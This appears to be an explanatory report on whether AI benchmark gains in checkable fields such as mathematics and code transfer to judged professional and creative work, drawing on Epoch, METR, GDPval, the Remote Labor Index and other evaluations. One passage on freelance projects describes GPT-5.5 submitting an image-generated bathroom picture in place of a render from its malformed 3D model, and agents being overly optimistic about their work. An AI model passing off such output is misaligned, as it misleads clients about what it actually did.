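Scale can also raise scores in every field at once. A larger model pretrained on more text learns more law and more mathematics, whether or not later training on mathematics helps with law.

Comparing old models with new ones makes the correlations stronger still. Imagine that a model's score in each field is the sum of two parts, one that depends on its generation and is the same in every field, and one that is a separate strength in that field. The correlation between two fields is then:

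variance between generations / (variance between generations + variance of separate strengths)

If the average scores of model generations have a standard deviation of 15 points, and models' separate strengths in each field have a standard deviation of 5, the correlation between scores in two fields is 225/250, or 0.9, even though it is zero among models of the same generation. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own data, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

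A correlation also does not measure how much models improve in each field. If three successive models score 20, 50 and 80 in mathematics but 40, 42 and 44 in essay writing, the correlation between the two fields is 1, even though the mathematics score rose by 60 points and the essay score by only 4.

### Epoch AI's general factor

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which in its usual form is:

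expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index covered 39 benchmarks, a model's single capability number predicted its scores on them well. A highly specialised model can get a low index even if it is excellent in its own field.

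Epoch AI also compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank therefore depends somewhat on the field, but more on the model's overall strength. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, so the individual correlations can be imprecise.

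For its PCA, Epoch used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, ranging from 0.30 for the science questions in GPQA to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Most models lacked some scores, so Epoch estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This may have made the common factor look stronger, because an estimated score can't reflect a strength or weakness that similar models lack.

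The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. It had positive weights on tests of agents that do office tasks or operate a computer, and negative weights on tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch took this as slight evidence for the contingent view, and saw stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on training tasks for particular industries. If that view is right, progress can stay broad only while companies can afford to pay for it in each field.

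Other researchers disagree about how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another that year found only one. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, took time into account, using 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. He too found that scores were strongly and positively related, and compared the pattern to the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests.

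The choice of benchmarks matters more here than the number of factors. A program can score each of the 12 benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch's first component. Their common factor therefore shows that models good at some checkable tasks tend to be good at others, but it doesn't show whether tasks scored by judgement would fit the same pattern.

### Task length in different fields

Percentages on two benchmarks are hard to compare because one test may simply be easier. METR's time horizons avoid part of this problem by measuring tasks by how long people take to do them. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software tasks with benchmarks in other fields:

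| Field | Time horizon of the best models | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and competition mathematics | About 50 to 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by looking at the screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not directly comparable | About 0.6 doublings a year |

Computer use was improving about as fast as programming, but from a much lower level. Its time horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter, which amounts to a lag of 21 to 27 months if horizons double every four months. Self-driving was falling further behind, with a horizon that doubled every 20 months. Models can therefore improve in all these fields while remaining far more capable in some than in others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will range over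 several orders of magnitude.

Software has the longest record. METR (2026) updated its tasks in January and, keeping its earlier estimates for the oldest models, still found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019. Growth has been faster recently, doubling about every four months. No comparable series exists for fields such as legal argument or fiction, partly because the method requires a clear rule for whether an attempt succeeded.

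Computer use has also improved a lot since METR's comparison. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer test of this skill, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI advertises computer use as one of the model's main strengths, so it presumably trained the model directly for this skill. The contingent view predicts that a weak field will catch up after a company invests in it.

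### The dispute over tasks without automatic checks

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which is about AI systems that could develop their own successors, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark thought progress was unlikely to stall. They reasoned that every capability Anthropic can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including "squishier" ones that are harder to check, such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, replied that AI performance improves less on tasks without automatic checks and may level off at a lower level.

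Favaro and Clark published several of the measurements behind their claim:

| What Anthropic measured | How it scored the result | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | Timing and correctness checks | 3 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |
| Success in the most open-ended programming sessions | A Claude model's verdict | About 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
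| Choosing a better next step than a researcher had | A Claude model's verdict | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

All three improved, but at different rates. The odds of success in open-ended sessions rose about ninefold in six months, while the odds of choosing the better next step rose by a factor of 1.7 in five months.

The open-ended sessions are also weaker evidence about judged tasks than the label suggests, because a task could count as open-ended even if its solution could be tested. Anthropic classed a task as open-ended if it had no clear specification and the engineer did not know what the answer would look like. In its example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Nobody could have written down the answer beforehand, but Claude could test each idea by running the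 jobs.

Choosing the next step in a research project is closer to a judged task. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and gone off course, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A Claude model that could see how the session ended then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. With so few cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it did not automatically favour Claude.

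These numbers fit Ord's claim that tasks without automatic checks improve less, but they don't prove it, because the three measures have no common scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. Going from a threefold to a 52-fold speedup may be easier or harder than going from 51% to 64% in choosing research steps. The rapid recent gains on *TasteVal* don't settle this either, because that test gives every attempt a score.

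Ord's other claim, that such tasks may level off lower, is even harder to test while scores are rising. Suppose one skill follows an S-shaped curve towards 100% and another follows a curve of the same steepness towards 60%:

| Year | Skill that levels off at 100% | Skill that levels off at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 26.9 | 22.8 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 37.5 |
| 6 | 88.1 | 55.5 |

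For the first two years, ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. That no bend has appeared so far is therefore weak evidence that judged skills will reach the same level as checkable ones.

Favaro and Clark allowed for Ord's view. They wrote that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and that the judgement of a great researcher might not come from more computing power and data. But they suspected that AI systems would fail at "research taste" for a while and then learn it, as they did with explaining jokes. They and Ord disagree mainly about whether the remaining gap will eventually close.

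### Removing cyberattack material from training

Epoch AI suggested distinguishing between the deep and contingent views by testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results still follow general capability. Outsiders don't know what a model trained on, so they don't know what would be unusual for it. A developer can get around this by deliberately removing a subject from the training data.

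The Chinese company Moonshot did roughly that with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it released in October 2026. Anyone can download the weights, so Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training to limit misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the results on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
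|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The score rose by 57.2 points with the cyberattack material and by 47.7 points without it, so 83% of the improvement didn't depend on that material. This is much better evidence of transfer than a correlation, because Moonshot compared two versions of one model that differed in a known way. But cutting the material looks more important if one counts failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of tasks.

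The skill of exploiting software flaws probably came from other programming work. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro had much more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of kinds of task at once. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it fails, and keep trying until something works. It can practise all of this by fixing ordinary bugs. A program can also check whether an attack succeeded, so this is transfer from some checkable tasks to a closely related one.

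It is unclear how far the transfer extends, partly because Moonshot's description doesn't make clear where it drew the line between cyberattack material and ordinary software security work, such as finding and repairing flaws. If Moonshot kept the ordinary security work in the training, the model had practised most of what an attacker does. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, which may already have learned about hacking from its pretraining text, and the extra training could have made the model better at using that knowledge.

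K3 may also have been an unusually low starting point. The Decoder reported that in government tests it lagged far behind leading American models at exploiting flaws, so part of K3.1 Pro's gain could have come from a broadly capable model catching up in one weak field. According to the same article, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If K3.1 Pro learned from another company's model, some of its skill could have come from that model's training.

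### Language models that control robots

Controlling a robot is much further from mathematics and code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested general-purpose language models on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new scene with a different room, layout and lighting.

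OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five of 90 attempts to load a dish into a dishwasher succeeded, and no model got any laundry into a washing machine.

The models were most reliable at navigation, where in every attempt every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. Most models also played the full melody in most attempts. They did worst at handling awkward objects such as dishes and laundry. These results are compatible with the idea that reasoning and programming skills transfer to robots but dexterity does not. However, programming skill mattered unusually much in this set-up because the models worked through the same kind of software that coding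 agents use. The models could also learn from practice attempts during the test, so their scores measure both how quickly they adapt and what they already knew.

General models can beat models built for robots. In a simulated test that Nvidia published in October, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 74.8% of object-handling tasks, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised model, Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) reported. But this doesn't show that a general model can replace a specialist in a real robot. Astra has to pause for seconds at a time to compute its next movement and is far too large to run on board, according to Williams's *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026).

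The timing of these gains does not fit a single ability that steadily improves performance in every field. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, a year in which language models improved rapidly at programming. Over the next three months, the leading system's odds of success on those tasks rose 21-fold, and general language models took the top two places in Playground's overall ranking.

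One explanation is that robot tasks have what Epoch's index would treat as a steep curve, so models fail almost completely until they are good enough and then improve quickly. Williams points to a jump in Astra's spatial reasoning, which also appeared in its 3D models of houses and car transmissions. The other explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra directly on robot tasks. OpenAI had its own robotics team until November 2026, when it moved the researchers into other divisions because its general models were already doing well at such tasks. The technology site Gizchina's *OpenAI is Training Robots in Secret* had earlier reported that about 100 people were recording movements for the company with hand-held copies of robot arms. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which may or may not have included those recordings or simulated robots.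 If it included neither, Astra's skill with robots would be one of the most distant cases of transfer so far, although robot tasks are also verifiable, since a program decides whether each attempt succeeded.

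## How current models do on professional and creative work

Programs can grade most of the benchmarks whose scores have risen together. For office work, medical advice and design, people have to assess the result, or at least decide what a good result contains. In April 2026, the best model matched or beat professionals in about 85% of comparisons on well-specified office tasks that take about a day. That July, the best model reached only about 16% on longer freelance projects, mostly multimedia work. Companies also train models directly on such work, so these scores alone can't show how much skill transferred from mathematics and code.

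### Office work compared with a professional's

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from real jobs. It covers 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy, favouring occupations with high total wages and mostly digital work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, a finished product and often reference files. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

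For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation rank unlabelled work, spending more than an hour on each comparison. In the original study, each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The main score is usually the share of comparisons in which the model's work beat or tied with the professional's.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in that study, at 47.6%, and GPT-5 scored 38.8%, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality*. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

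Because ties count as successes, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, it would win 40% and score 60%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) breaks down GPT-5.2's score of 71% into 50% wins and 21% ties. The model lost the other 29%, so it was clearly ahead even with ties set aside.

Presentation accounts for part of the score. In the original study, GPT-5 was better at following instructions and doing calculations, but experts liked the look of Claude's documents and slides. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Opus 4.1 won 46% of comparisons when the output was a PDF and 14% when it was plain text. Different occupations use different formats, so appearance may not explain the whole gap. However, prompting GPT-5 to check its files and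 avoid formatting faults raised its win rate by five points.

The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. They could sometimes guess which model had produced a file, because Grok's output occasionally included its name. Brand and Burnham found another source of error. About 5% of the tasks assume a date that has now passed, so a model asked to forecast the energy market for early 2025, for example, can look up what happened.

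### Ratings from pairwise choices

Preference arenas, such as Chatbot Arena, don't use a professional's work as a standard. They turn people's choices between pairs of answers into ratings. Under the Elo system, which comes from chess, the expected share of wins for model A against model B is:

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* applies this system to the public GDPval tasks. Brand and Burnham note that an earlier version used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge instead of people. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports version 2 ratings of 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,494 for GPT-5.5. The 254-point gap means Sol should win about 81% of comparisons with GPT-5.5.

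By November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led version 2.1 with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856, but their margins of error overlap. The ratings are relative, because Artificial Analysis sets the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1,600 points. They measure which models a judge prefers, not whether a client would accept the work.

### Freelance projects

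The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests models on projects that clients have paid freelancers to complete. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built it with the data company Scale AI. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. The projects came from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. For one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

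Human evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's, judging it as a reasonable client would. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When the benchmark launched in 2025, the agent Manus had the highest rate, 2.5%, and GPT-5 reached 1.7%, according to the United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

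Some of this increase came from better test conditions. The first models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their work for them to revise. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with the usual $50, because its tokens cost more.

Even Fable 5's better work often falls short of what a client would accept. One project was to make a new version of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of from its 3D model, which was malformed.

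GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the RLI. RLI projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks and mostly require images, video, audio or 3D models, while GDPval mostly involves research and writing. On both tests, people judge the model's work by comparing it with a professional's, so the lack of an answer key can't explain the gap.

Task length doesn't explain the gap either. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours. Brand and Burnham also looked at APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks that take about two hours. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval, even though the APEX-Agents tasks were shorter. The developers of APEX-Agents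 had revised the tasks to make them harder for models and added irrelevant files.

Low scores extend beyond work graded by judgement. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) reported that the best model scored only 12% on a new set of difficult professional tasks. These included software engineering and cybersecurity, where developers can check much of the work automatically.

### When a model replaces the human judge

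The Center for AI Safety also tried to automate the grading. Its judge, a model working as an agent, opened both sets of files in the proper applications and decided whether a client would accept the new work. The researchers adjusted it until its results for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then gave it work from two newer models:

| Model | Rate from human judges | Rate from the automated judge |
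|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3 | about 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25 | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33 | 18.8 |

The automated judge ranked the models almost correctly but made the improvement look several times larger than it was. Faults in newer models' work are probably harder to spot. To catch GPT-5.5's false bathroom picture, for example, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, which is the kind of computer work models still do badly.

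This result also matters for the transfer experiments, most of which used models to judge open-ended answers. A judge that agrees with people about weak models can still exaggerate the gains of stronger ones. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, but that figure doesn't show whether the grader's errors favour newer models.

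### Medical advice

In tests of medical advice, doctors often write the criteria for a good answer instead of grading every response themselves. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, with criteria that physicians wrote. A model can check each response against these criteria.

On HealthBench Professional, a related test, GPT-5.5 scored 49.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9%, but the newer Fable 5.1 scored lower, at 58.1%.

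OpenAI also trains on health data, so these gains may not come from transfer. The criteria can also miss important qualities. For example, a response may mention every point on a doctor's list without making clear to a frightened patient which one matters most.

### Creative writing and design

Progress in creative writing is harder to measure because readers often disagree. In the blind comparison of short stories by reasoning and ordinary models, two readers agreed on the better story only 51.9% of the time. Suppose one story in each pair really is better, and each reader independently picks it with probability q. Two readers then agree with probability:

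q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this equal to 0.519 gives q of about 0.6. Under these assumptions, a model that wrote the better story every time would win only about 60% of the votes, whereas a model that solves every problem in a mathematics exam scores 100%. The readers' slight preference for GPT-5's stories could reflect a consistent advantage that they barely noticed, chance, or differences in their tastes.

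Professional writers or editors might agree more often than those students did, or they might notice faults in both stories that the students missed. The RLI results don't settle how well models write fiction either, because the projects mostly involve visual or audio work. They do show models improving at some creative work, judged by whether a client would accept it. For instance, Fable 5's animations were smoother and better synchronised with the voiceover than earlier models' animations.

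In OpenAI's results, GPT-6 Astra improved on Sol much more in one kind of creative work than in another. Astra scored 0.84, up from Sol's 0.19, on a test of turning printed string quartets into digital notation, which a program can check. On OpenAI's internal design tasks, the score rose only from 47.4% to 50.0%.

### Comparing gains on checkable and judged tests

The companies' published results allow rough comparisons of the same models on both kinds of test. The last column gives the gain as a share of the points the older model had missed:

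share = (new score − old score) / (100 − old score)

| Models | Test | Old score | New score | Gain in points | Share of missed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 27.1 | 35.4 | 8.3 | 11% |
| | GDPval (judged) | 83.0 | 84.9 | 1.9 | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | 72.5 | 83.0 | 10.5 | 38% |
| | HealthBench Professional (judged) | 49.5 | 60.5 | 11.0 | 22% |
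| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 69.2 | 80.0 | 10.8 | 35% |
| | RLI (judged) | 8.3 | 15.8 | 7.5 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | 83.0 | 97.6 | 14.6 | 86% |
| | HealthBench Professional (judged) | 60.5 | 63.4 | 2.9 | 7% |

Scores on checkable tasks usually rose more than scores on open-ended ones, but the size of the difference depends on how it is measured. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the mathematics score rose by over four times as many points as the GDPval score, but the two gains were almost equal as shares of the points GPT-5.4 had missed on each test. Fable 5 gained fewer points on the RLI than on the programming test, but its RLI score was nearly double its predecessor's.

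Scores from different tests aren't directly comparable on either measure. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in April and 72.5% on the revised version in July, so the choice of problems can affect a score more than the choice of model. Some GDPval tasks may leave little room to improve on the professional's work. A score of 60% on a health test doesn't mean that 60% of the responses were safe to follow.

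The set-up can also change scores on checkable tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its earlier reasoning available.

### Patel's case against relying on transfer

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks the way companies train their models shows how little they expect skills to transfer. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that companies pay for training tasks that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this preparation would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they can't, they are not close to replacing people at most work.

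Patel gave the example of a biologist who decides whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel answered that an employee doesn't need a separate training programme for each small part of a job. Slides differ between laboratories, and most jobs involve many such details that change from day to day.

One objection is that teaching a skill once during training is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but thought people who raise the objection underestimate how much a worker has to learn about a particular company. The companies would pay for some of this training even if models learned well on the job, so their spending is weaker evidence of poor transfer than it first appears.

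Patel's June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, added that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a program, but Amazon would block them if they all tried the same purchase on its website. A developer can build a copy of the site instead, but that takes a lot of work.

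Patel used this to explain why models had improved more slowly at operating a computer than at programming, even though a program can check whether an order went through. He acknowledged other causes, including a shortage of good visual training data. Winning a court case or building a business is even harder to practise. The result is eventually clear, but it may take years, and nobody can replay those years with one decision changed.

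The argument could explain why AI improves less on tasks without automatic checks, as Ord believes. Even a perfect judge of business decisions would still have to wait for the market's response, so better judges would not solve this problem.

Soon after Patel's essay, AI models quickly got better at using computers. GPT-5.5 scored 47.5% on OSWorld 2.0, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released that July, scored 62.6%. This is consistent with Patel's expectation that progress would be rapid once AI systems could build good copies of websites themselves. He was less certain about transfer, and called it an open question whether training on enough repeatable tasks would produce a general problem-solver.

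### How large the spillover might be

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant guessed that less than 10% of the improvement on checkable tasks spills over to tasks without a verifier. On this scale, 100% would mean that both kinds improved in full proportion:

spillover = improvement on unchecked tasks / improvement on checked tasks

The participant said this was a rough guess and that they did not know which tasks the companies had trained on. Another participant suggested measuring how much extra practice is needed to make up for training on the wrong task. For closely related tasks, such as solving olympiad problems and comparing the clarity of two proofs, this second participant guessed three to ten times as many examples.

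The published scores can't show whether the 10% estimate is right. Dividing the point gains in the table gives "spillovers" of 20% to 105%. Dividing the shares of missed points instead lowers the figure for Sol and Astra from 20% to 9% and raises that for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from 23% to 98%. The ratios also include any improvement from direct training, which isn't transfer. OpenAI, for example, says it trained Astra specifically for professional settings.

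The controlled experiments are better evidence for a low estimate, at least for small models, because mathematics training did little to improve conversation in models that could already answer users. But those experiments compared mathematics training with chat training, so they did not measure spillover in the sense used on the forum.

### Whether useful habits carry over

Others in the discussion thought the low estimate ignored how much better current models are. One suggested asking Claude Opus 4.5 to explain a paper or plan follow-up experiments, tasks that a model with only pretraining would do far worse. That is true, but Opus 4.5 has also learned from example answers and human preferences. The same participant acknowledged that enough written examples might achieve as much as reinforcement learning, but would cost too much.

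Another participant proposed that RLVR has two general benefits, teaching a model to write notes that don't confuse it later and to work in a sensible order, such as reading documentation before writing code and testing the code afterwards. The person who had guessed 10% agreed that some habits carry over, probably including backtracking. The two disagreed partly about expectations, because many people had hoped for much broader transfer.

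The evaluations only partly support the claim about habits. GPT-5 and the earlier reasoning model o3 did better on GDPval when they reasoned for longer, so longer reasoning helps with some professional work. However, GPT-5 visually inspected its finished files in only 15% of cases by default, compared with 97% when the researchers told it to check them.

The Center for AI Safety saw the same problem on freelance projects. Its agents were too optimistic about their own work and rarely examined it critically, so the researchers added a separate critic. Coding agents get constant practice at finding their mistakes when tests run after every change, but the agents evidently didn't apply that habit reliably to a floor plan or an advertisement.

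Neither GDPval nor the RLI tests Patel's main concern, because a model receives everything it needs at the start and doesn't spend months learning how a company works. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge or conversations with colleagues. Brand and Burnham therefore expect models with high scores to change jobs without fully automating them, with people spending more time delegating work and checking it.
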